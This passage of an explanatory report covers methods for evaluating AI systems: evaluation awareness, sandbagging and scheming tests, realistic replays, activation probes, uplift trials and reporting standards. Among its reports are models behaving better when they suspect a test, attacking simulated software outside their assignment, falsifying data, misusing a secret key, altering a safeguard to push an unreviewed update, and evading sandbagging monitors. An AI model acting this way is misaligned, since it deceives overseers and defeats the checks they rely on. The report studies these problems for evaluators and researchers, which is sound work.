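The result is good evidence that GPT-5.5 did not underperform in this situation, and it depends little on the samples that showed awareness. If the 52% awareness rate held for the task with a 99.6% score, and every wrong answer fell among the other 48% of samples, the model would still have answered more than 99% of that 48% correctly. But nobody would have known that the situation was making the model suspicious without reading its reasoning.

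The test doesn't show what GPT-5.5 would do if it had a reason to sandbag and didn't suspect a check for sandbagging. A model that recognises a sandbagging test has an obvious reason to answer correctly. The samples without signs of awareness don't settle this, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

### Evaluation awareness in autumn 2026

In tests of a model's tendencies, evaluation awareness usually makes the model look safer. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that measured this effect directly in OpenAI's o3. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed remarks about being tested from its reasoning, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks elsewhere.

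Awareness of being tested can also make a model look less safe. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cyber challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model went outside its assignment and attacked simulated open-source software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. In its reasoning, the model often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. The Institute is running further experiments, but notes that models from other developers have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

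Apollo Research found signs that Astra was aware of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it couldn't tell how much of this large difference came from awareness. It also had only three days for testing. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about its alignment.

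Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of the model's automated audit transcripts, measurements of its internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the results.

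Measuring that effect can be simple. peralice added one sentence to a test prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

The shop could do the same with its 1,000 extra high-risk conversations, replaying them once as they are and once with a sentence announcing a test. If disclosures fell from 30 to 10, the announcement would have changed the assistant's behaviour, and the ordinary replay could be trusted only if the assistant hadn't already identified it as a test. If the number stayed at 30, the assistant might behave the same way in tests as elsewhere, or it might have identified the ordinary replay as a test too.

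### Why testers can't simply correct for awareness

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 10,000 test runs, and its reasoning shows awareness of being tested in 5,000 of those runs. In the worst case, the model behaves well whenever it is aware of the test, so all 10 incidents come from the other 5,000 runs. The misbehaviour rate without awareness is then 0.2%, rather than the 0.1% measured across all runs. Testers could accept a correction of that size.

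But if the model had also recognised the test in 4,900 of the other 5,000 runs without writing that it had, the 10 incidents would come from only 100 runs, and the rate would be 10%. The correction depends almost entirely on how often this silent awareness occurs, which is the hardest part to measure. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, where the model wrote about being tested in 0.8% of cases, while measurements of its internal activity suggested unwritten awareness in 6.5%.

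### More realistic tests

Testers can give a model fewer clues that it is being tested by building tests from real work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra write a new one, while another language model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Examples included using a service's secret key without permission and changing a safeguard to push through an unreviewed update.

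To check how realistic the simulations were, OpenAI showed a judge model the original and simulated versions of each task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Yet Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that the awareness seen in Astra's reasoning explains the improvement, though awareness that it didn't write down still could.

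The method is good at predicting how a new model will handle familiar work. It can't show what a model would do in a situation that has never come up, such as a first chance to disable its own monitoring undetected. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers.

### Reading reasoning and measuring activations

Evaluators discovered most of the awareness described above by reading models' reasoning, but this method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra writes shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and leaves out more of the evidence that a monitor needs. In passages of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform without getting caught, it evaded even monitors built to detect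 sandbagging. These tests show what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI reports that it breaks rules less often than its predecessor when nobody tells it to. But this ability weakens any later argument that a model can't be sandbagging because its reasoning contains no sign of it.

*Activations*, the numbers a network computes while it produces an answer, may reveal that a model is aware of being tested even when it doesn't write this down. Researchers can train a detector on pairs of prompts that differ in whether they look like a test, then apply it to other runs. They can also suppress the activation pattern linked to test awareness and see whether behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need the same tools, and that training can disguise written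 answers more easily than activations.

Nobody has a reliable record of when a model actually recognised a test, so researchers can't calculate a detector's sensitivity as the shop did with its planted disclosures. Suppressing a pattern may also change other things, such as how carefully the model reads its instructions. If it does, an increase in misbehaviour would not be due to reduced awareness alone.

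### Reviewing the training run

An earlier version of a model might reveal tendencies that the finished model can hide. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes this argument about *scheming*, in which a model pursues goals its developers don't want while hiding its intentions or abilities. Apollo thinks a scheming model can escape detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and people can't follow its reasoning. There may be a period during training when one of these conditions doesn't yet hold.

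Apollo proposes that outsiders review training in three ways:

- Checkpoint evaluations test saved versions of the model from different stages of training, to see whether a worrying tendency appeared and then vanished from view.
- Data inspections examine the training examples, tasks and reward signals, to find out whether training rewarded the tendency.
- Process reviews examine the developer's record of what it noticed during training and what it changed in response.

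Process reviews address a problem that no test of the final model can detect. Suppose a developer sees alarming reasoning from a model, adds training examples with more acceptable reasoning, and repeats this 20 times. Each fix may be sensible, but together the fixes select for a model whose reasoning looks acceptable, whether or not its goals have changed.

Training data and methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Developers have little reason to share them until reviewers have a proven way to review them, and reviewers can't develop one without access. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs or small slices of data. It admits that nobody knows how much corrective training is too much, and that scheming might emerge without being detectable at any stage. Apollo also plans to carry out such reviews itself, so it would benefit from demand for them.

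### Whether behavioural tests can still support claims about tendencies

Apollo Research, which takes the most sceptical position, holds that evaluators should now assume that models are always aware of being tested, and that this awareness materially affects any test in which evaluators see only a model's inputs and outputs. On this view, a low rate of misbehaviour in such a test is weak evidence of how the model will behave after release.

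Developers still rely on these tests, with caveats. OpenAI treats Astra's improvement across several kinds of test as "some evidence" that its good behaviour carries over to new situations. A few days after release, the company revised the system card to stress that an absence of failures does not establish reliability elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout its models is very unlikely. One of its four supporting claims rests on the company's alignment assessment, and another on experience with earlier models. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. This could weaken both claims, so they are not fully independent.

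METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might become *more* concerned, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of misbehaviour could therefore mean that the model is safer or that it hides problems better, and METR says evaluators cannot tell which from testing before release without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

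The sceptics are right to doubt behavioural tests of claims such as "this model would not deceive its developers if it could get away with it". A model that would deceive them has a reason to behave well in the tests meant to catch it, so repeating those tests adds almost no evidence. Behavioural tests remain useful for claims about mistakes and bad habits, which a model has less reason to hide. If the shop's assistant discloses an address because it confuses two customers with the same surname, it will probably do so whether or not it suspects a test. Failures are also informative if testers check whether the model believed the situation was real. But comparing two models now needs more care, since the newer one may misbehave less often only because it recognises more of the tests.

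## Whether test results hold in real use

A test's result may not hold outside the test setting, even if the test measures the right property and scores it correctly. This failure of external validity can happen because the product people use differs from the one the testers evaluated, because people make requests the testers didn't script, or because harm depends on what happens after the model answers.

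### A test of chatbots' voting answers

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search summaries. Testers asked each product common questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that in an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. About one in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

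Such figures can depend on how the testers accessed each product, which Gardner does not specify. Claude, for example, is available through Anthropic's consumer app and through a developer interface that programmers use to connect it to their own software.

Claude's consumer app has an election banner that directs people to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter resource, and Anthropic says that Claude can look up recent developments when web search is enabled. A test through the developer interface would not include the banner, or web search unless the testers switched it on. Testers can measure the effect of such differences by asking Claude the same questions through the app and the developer interface and comparing the error rates.

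People also use Claude through apps that other companies build on the developer interface. Someone who asks a voting question in one of these apps gets only the features and safeguards that the company has set up. A test through the developer interface may therefore be more relevant to a claim about these apps than a test of Anthropic's own app.

An earlier study, States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), tested only consumer products. It reports no factual errors in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search, collected in January and February. This doesn't contradict the later figure of one in ten for ChatGPT, because the two studies used different questions, states, months and marking rules. The result is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because Google replaced many of its written election summaries with lists of links during the study, leaving at least 79 of the 402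 responses with no sentence that could be wrong. The study also counted incompleteness separately from inaccuracy, and ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time.

### Testing the system that people use

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends that evaluators reach a system the way its users do, with the same filters, tools and memory of past sessions, while keeping the test isolated from live services. It also recommends testing the parts of a system separately when the whole system performs poorly. Suppose the shop's assistant disclosed data in 30 of the extra 1,000 high-risk conversations. In 24 it had opened the wrong customer's record, and in the other 6 it had opened the right record but repeated a gift recipient's address. Restricting its access to records would prevent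 only the first 24 disclosures.

Even with the right system, the shop's replay is limited because the customer's messages are fixed. If the assistant asks for a postcode, the customer's next message may answer a different question that a member of staff asked in the original conversation. The replay makes less sense as the conversation goes on. The shop could instead give a paid tester or a language model a short description of each customer's problem and let them respond freely. They might also behave differently from real customers, so the shop should compare their messages with the original ones.

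### Changing users and missing steps

People's questions also change over time. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 0.51% of American conversations on its consumer app were about elections or voting, in a week of 250,000 conversations before the midterms. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported a share of more than 5% on Election Day. People mostly wanted information, but in judicial races and ballot measures they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide. The test by Innovating for the Public Good covered races for Congress and governor, so it largely missed the contests in which people were most likely to ask for that help.

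A change in the mix of questions can change the error rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 30% of questions about voting rules and 5% of questions about candidates. If 20% of the questions are about voting rules, it is wrong 10% of the time overall. If that share rises to 60% in the last week before an election, the error rate doubles to 20%. If testers publish the error rate for each type of question, others can calculate the overall rate for a different mix.

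A wrong answer also doesn't always cause harm. Gardner reports that 5.9% of the voting answers could mislead someone into, for example, missing a deadline. That would happen only if a voter believed the answer, acted on it and didn't see a correction in time. The test did not measure how often this happened, so its error rates can't be converted into a number of lost votes.

Benefits at one step of a process can also disappear before the final output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code but did not release correspondingly more new software. A company that measured only lines of code would have overestimated the benefit.

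### How an uplift study works

An uplift study covers more of these steps because it measures what people achieve with and without AI. The largest public example in a biology laboratory is the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether language models help beginners with the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The design had six parts.

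1. **Participants.** They should resemble the people the claim is about. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 adults around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They were stand-ins for malicious beginners, whom nobody can recruit.
2. **Randomisation.** Chance decides who gets the AI, so that the groups differ in skill and motivation only by luck. An independent statistician assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group.
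3. **Control condition.** The control group should have whatever people would use without the AI. Here it had the internet, with AI tools blocked. The AI group had the internet too, so the trial measured what the models added to it.
4. **Outcome.** Researchers choose the main measure in advance. In this trial it was completing three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus.
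5. **Analysis.** Researchers fix their statistical plan before they know who was in which group. They also keep dropouts in the main analysis, since people may leave because they are failing. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not having finished.
6. **Blinding.** Participants inevitably knew whether they had AI, and their expectations may have affected their effort. The people who measured the samples and analysed the data did not know, because couriers mixed samples from both groups under coded names.

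### What the laboratory trial found

After eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) had completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The models may still have helped beginners despite this result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of about 2.1. That ratio is inside the interval, so the trial could not rule out the relative effect it was designed to find. The tasks were too hard, and at the control group's success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

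Other measures suggested some benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. Together, the results support the claim that mid-2025 models did not greatly improve beginners' success in the laboratory within eight weeks.

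On-screen tasks gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) found that beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them. Much of the difference between the trials probably comes from the physical work, which a model can describe but not perform. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

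The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available partway through. In the DNA task, these models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and people have had more practice with AI since. These changes would probably help less with tasks that require steady hands or judging the health of cells by eye. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

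### METR's trials of software developers

METR randomised tasks instead of people, assigning each task at random to allow or forbid AI tools. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Because every developer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between developers mattered less, and a small group could give a useful answer.

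In a trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with early-2025 AI tools, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They believed that AI had made them 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. The trial supported a claim about experienced developers working on familiar code with those tools.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that for ten developers from the original trial, tasks now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more), so both intervals include no effect.

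METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time on four of them, reducing the total from 100 hours to 80. If the developer submits only the other six, the trial measures no benefit. METR thinks the true speed-up in early 2026 was probably larger than its estimates, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

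METR's latest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids asking anyone to work without AI. It randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the task was fixed, developers couldn't hold back the work that suits AI best. But the pilot covers only one task. It also compares two models, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

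Models also keep changing while researchers run trials and write them up. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, and the study that found a 19% slowdown is older. Neither result can support a claim about current models without a separate argument that the same obstacles remain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

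### What uplift researchers say goes wrong

These difficulties are common. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies, nearly all of them randomised controlled trials (RCTs). The studies had a median of 110 participants, and biology was the most common subject. Four of the problems the practitioners described are especially hard to avoid with AI.

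| Problem | How it affects a study | Proposed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Changing models | A provider updates the model or its filters partway through, so participants don't all receive the same help | Guaranteed access to a fixed, labelled version |
| Shifting baselines | AI spreads into ordinary software, so a control group without AI no longer resembles normal working life | State what the AI replaces, and agree on standard control conditions |
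| Uneven skill with AI | A beginner may get little from a model that a practised user finds very helpful | Train everyone, measure skill beforehand, and balance the groups by it |
| Leakage between groups | Control participants secretly use AI or learn from people who have it | Block websites, separate the groups, and let people admit to breaking the rules without penalty |

Leakage, where people in the control group use AI, makes AI look less useful than it is. If 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it, the true gain is 20 points. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI, that group's success rate rises to 14% and the measured gain falls to 16 points. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

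Practitioners also suggested sharing libraries of tasks, using AI agents in place of people in pilot runs, and building studies around products that companies release in phases. Testing a fixed version of a model gives a clearer result, but people may have stopped using that version by the time the study appears. Training all participants also has a drawback, because it makes them more skilled than ordinary users. One interviewee pointed out that studies measure how well people use AI now, while officials often want to know how well people will use it after several years of practice. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the list of problems may leave out those that companies keep confidential.

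Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, turn similar concerns into 33 guidelines. They ask researchers to fix model versions and to state which people, tasks and settings a result applies to. They also recommend a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, instead of the usual 5%. Like a correction for multiple tests, this stricter threshold makes real dangers harder to establish. For a claim that a model gives attackers little help, the upper end of the confidence interval is more useful than whether the result is statistically significant.

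### Cheaper evidence

Few developers can run an eight-week trial for every model, but expert review is much quicker. A virologist can read a model's instructions and judge whether they would work, and may notice errors that a beginner would miss. But experts can also fill gaps in the instructions without thinking about it, which makes the model seem more useful to beginners than it is.

Reviewers are also limited by what they are allowed to see and publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so readers can't fully check METR's conclusions.

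In an *open-world evaluation*, the system carries out long, realistic tasks without a fixed script or a single right answer. The shop might ask 20 testers to place real orders and spend two weeks sending gifts, changing address and sharing accounts, while staff read every transcript. This could reveal a failure nobody had thought to test for, such as the assistant still sending delivery updates to a former housemate. It would not give a reliable failure rate, because 20 people are too few and the shop would have asked them to behave unusually.

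A staged release provides evidence from real customers while limiting the harm. If the shop gives the assistant to 5% of customers, it gets about 2,500 conversations a month. At a disclosure rate of 0.2%, about 5 of these would contain a disclosure, compared with 100 in a full launch. A month with no disclosures would put the upper bound on the rate at about 0.12%, just above the shop's limit, so the staged release would have to continue for a few more days. The shop should choose the customers at random, because volunteers may be unusually comfortable with AI. A practitioner in the interview study recommends using such releases to compare people who have a product with people who don't have it yet.

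Monitoring after launch covers the most conversations, but it counts only the failures someone detects. Suppose the full launch leads to 20 disclosures a month, and customers report 2 of them. Complaints alone would suggest a rate of 1 in 25,000 conversations, when the true rate is 1 in 2,500. Customers are likely to underreport disclosures because the person whose data leaked usually doesn't know. The shop's automated judge would catch about 18 of the 20 and raise about 250 false alarms. Staff could read all the flagged conversations in a few days.

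Rare events are hard to study even in large samples. In Anthropic's 250,000 conversations, requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002% of American use, or at most five conversations. Monitoring is also a poor basis for claims about catastrophic misuse, because a single event caught too late could be a disaster.

### Whether a benchmark predicts field outcomes

A developer can check directly whether test scores predict results in real use. It needs a test score and a measured outcome from real use for several versions of a system. It works out the relationship from the earlier versions, writes down a prediction for the next one before launch, and compares that prediction with the measured outcome.

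Suppose the shop has released eight versions of its assistant. For each, it knows the share of complaints resolved in the replay and the share of real customers whose problem was still solved a week later. In the first six versions, the real figure averaged 12 points below the replay figure. The seventh scores 84% in the replay, so the shop predicts 72%, and the real figure is 71%. Assuming the seventh would match the sixth version's 66% would have been much less accurate, so the replay is useful. The eighth version remembers customers' earlier conversations. It scores 88%, so the shop predicts 76%, but the real figure is 62%. The replay started every conversation with an empty memory, so it missed cases in which the assistant confused an old complaint with a new one.

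The relationship therefore holds only while the system and its use stay roughly the same. It is also much easier to establish for common outcomes than for rare ones. If one replay of 6,000 conversations contains one disclosure and the next contains none, the results can't show whether fewer disclosures in the replay mean fewer after launch. For dangerous capabilities, nobody can ethically validate a benchmark by waiting for attacks. The nearest alternative is an uplift study with a harmless substitute, and the laboratory trial suggests that strong scores on biology benchmarks overstate how much a model helps beginners with physical work.

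Without such a check, a developer should claim only what it observed and list its assumptions. The shop could say that it replayed 6,000 conversations from the past year through its assistant, with its live filters and a copy of the order database, and that the assistant disclosed another customer's data once. It should add that it has not yet tested how customers respond to the assistant itself. It would need evidence from a staged release to claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 customers' conversations will contain a disclosure.

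If causing harm requires several steps, a model's failure on a test of one step can support a claim of safety, provided that the step is necessary and the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed. A model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because people may still fail at the other steps. But the developer can no longer cite the tested step as the obstacle, and has to show that one of the other steps would stop an attacker.

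## Recording results and knowing when they expire

Suppose that eight months after the test, a data protection official asks the shop how it got its result of 1 disclosure in 6,000 conversations. The assistant has been updated twice since then, so the official also asks whether the result still applies. Both answers depend on what the shop wrote down at the time of the test.

### What to keep

A complete record lets someone who was not there reconstruct the result. For the replay, it includes:

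- the exact model version, the company hosting it, its settings and standing instructions, and the state of its tools and filters;
- the 6,000 conversations, the method of drawing them, and the copy of the order database;
- the harness and scoring code, identified by a commit hash (a code that picks out one exact state of a program);
- the limits on tokens, time and attempts;
- full transcripts of what the assistant received, looked up and wrote;
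- the markers' instructions and their verdict on each conversation or, for an automated judge, its version, prompt and transcripts;
- every run the shop left out, with the reason;
- the analysis plan, dated before the test, and any departures from it.

The record should also include small settings. El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a mismatched prompt format, or even different spacing, can shift a score considerably.

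Leaving out runs can change the verdict. Suppose 12 of the 6,000 conversations crash, and the shop drops them and reports 1 disclosure in 5,988. If the assistant revealed an address in two of the 12 before the crash, the true count is 3, which leaves the claim undecided under the shop's rule. Outsiders can discover this only if the shop kept the 12 transcripts.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to label each log as a debugging, development or final run, and to record the settings they tried and discarded. The official could then see whether the replay was the only full run or the best of five. The Network also recommends numbering versions of the evaluation. If the shop's replay starts as 1.0.0, correcting a mistake in the answer key makes it 1.0.1, and adding conversations about a new service makes it 1.1.0. Replacing the fixed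 customer messages with simulated customers makes it 2.0.0, and the shop should not compare the new scores directly with the earlier ones.

### From the claim back to the raw data

With these records, the official can work backwards from the claim of "fewer than 1 in 1,000". The claim depends on the shop's decision rule and a count of 1. The count comes from a table of 6,000 verdicts, in which each row has an identifier that leads to the transcript, the marker's reason and the customer record the assistant opened. The shop's assurance case uses these identifiers to link its evidence to the raw data. If the shop learns that one marker misunderstood the instructions, it can also use them to find every verdict by that marker and every claim that relied on those verdicts.

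*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced the model through a randomised rollout, logs every case in which a doctor overrules it, and keeps records that outsiders can verify. The other has only the accuracy figure. The paper argues that only the first hospital can, with high confidence, defend its decision to use the model. It doesn't yet offer a way to measure that confidence, but the example shows why identical scores can deserve different amounts of trust.

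### When the model has changed or gone

The EU's Code of Practice defines reproducibility as requiring the same conditions, but the shop rents its model from a developer, who may change or withdraw it. If that happens, how much outsiders can still check depends on what remains from the evaluation.

Anyone with access to the same model version can rerun the test, but the count may differ because the model's answers vary. Three disclosures in a second run of 6,000 would not contradict one in the first, and the combined four in 12,000 would still support the claim.

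If the tested version of the model is no longer available but the transcripts remain, outsiders can have new graders score them again. This checks the original scoring, but not whether the model would usually behave as it did in those transcripts. If only a newer version is available, outsiders can test it with the same method, but a different result would not show that the original result was wrong.

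An evaluation record should therefore name the specific model version, such as "gpt-4-0613", because "GPT-4" has referred to several versions over time. Even a fixed name doesn't guarantee identical service, because the host can change how it runs the model.

### STREAM, Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards

Few readers will go through 6,000 transcripts, so they need a good summary. Researchers have proposed several formats for one. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, focus on the circumstances in which auditors worked. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a tool that collects published scores and flags what is missing from them. (*EvalCards* (2025) is a separate format with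 a similar name.)

| Format | What it covers | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | The threat, test items, grading, elicitation, results, comparison with people, and interpretation | Developers writing model reports, and outsiders assessing them |
| Audit Cards | Who the auditors were, what they tested and how, their access and resources, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work | Anyone deciding how far to trust an audit |
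| Evaluation Cards | Whether others could rerun a test, how well its benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether it is comparable with others | Researchers, through a detailed view, and policymakers, through a plain-language one |

STREAM has 28 criteria, each with a minimum standard worth half a point and a fuller one worth a whole point. The information must be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human comparison score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. If the developer tested a different version of the model from the one it released, it can estimate the difference by running both versions on a benchmark that is not saturated. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can still get full marks.

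In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, which they had helped design, to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report met the minimum for 16 of the 23 criteria, and at least one met the full standard for 8 of those 16. No report included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed its conclusions. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time and came out before STREAM did, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the industry or current practice.

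Reed and colleagues also show how an unexplained choice of test can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1 on a virology test where each question had one correct option. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model had to pick every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025. Seven described the auditors' access or resources. Only three covered how the auditors were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those three reports mostly discussed the people who provided human comparison scores. None of the 20 stated what would make its results out of date.

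Evaluation Cards cover more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. The tool traces each claim, such as "GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH", through up to five levels: the family of benchmarks, the collection that published the score, the exact benchmark, the subset of questions and the scoring rule. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, usually the token limit or the temperature. In the 180 cases where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, and the outside parties' entries included about 17% of them.

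Some of their other figures need more caution. The median benchmark had documentation for only 3 of the 28 expected fields (10.7%). But the tool had matching descriptions for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so much of this gap may come from documents it had not collected. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Among the 181 groups of comparable results from several organisations, 94 had differences of more than 5%. That threshold ignores sampling error, and a gap of this size can easily arise by chance on a 100-item test.

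NIST is also drafting templates for public documentation of AI systems. It took comments until 16 September and plans to submit a final draft to a standards organisation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

### What evaluators can withhold

Publishing everything could do harm. The shop's transcripts contain customers' addresses and the tricks that worked for impostors. A biological weapons test may contain dangerous instructions, and its items lose their value if developers train on them. Developers may also regard their elicitation methods as trade secrets.

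In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, part of Canada's industry ministry, ISED, recommends openness by default, with more disclosure for riskier systems. At a minimum, evaluators should state the test's purpose and the use it is meant to represent, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. They should withhold hazardous data, attack methods that would help criminals, and test items that might end up in training data.

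The institute suggests different levels of detail for different audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can receive sensitive details under controls, and developers may need the full list of weaknesses to fix them. The institute also advises keeping a large share of test items private, because a developer could use published items to generate similar training material. Evaluators still disagree about how large that share should be.

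The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes similar tiers, but would share in-depth evaluation methods only within trusted networks. STREAM, by contrast, calls for a detailed public account of elicitation, which readers need to interpret a low score. The Forum is an association of AI developers, who have an interest in publishing less.

Several methods can reduce the conflict:

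- Redaction removes the dangerous parts of an example and describes what is missing. One STREAM example replaces four steps of a laboratory protocol with a note that they ran to about 600 words.
- An invented example shows the style and difficulty of the items without revealing a real one.
- In an attestation, an independent party that has seen the withheld details confirms this publicly. STREAM gives credit for such statements, and Reed and colleagues want them to confirm that elicitation followed best practice.
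- A confidential annex contains the withheld material for a regulator or evaluator. The developer can publish a hash of the file, a short code that would reveal any later edit.

An attestation that only confirms receipt of the documents is worth little. The developer usually decides what counts as hazardous or secret, and may be tempted to apply those labels to anything embarrassing. If it publishes a list of what it withheld and why, outsiders can challenge categories that seem too broad.

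### What makes a result expire

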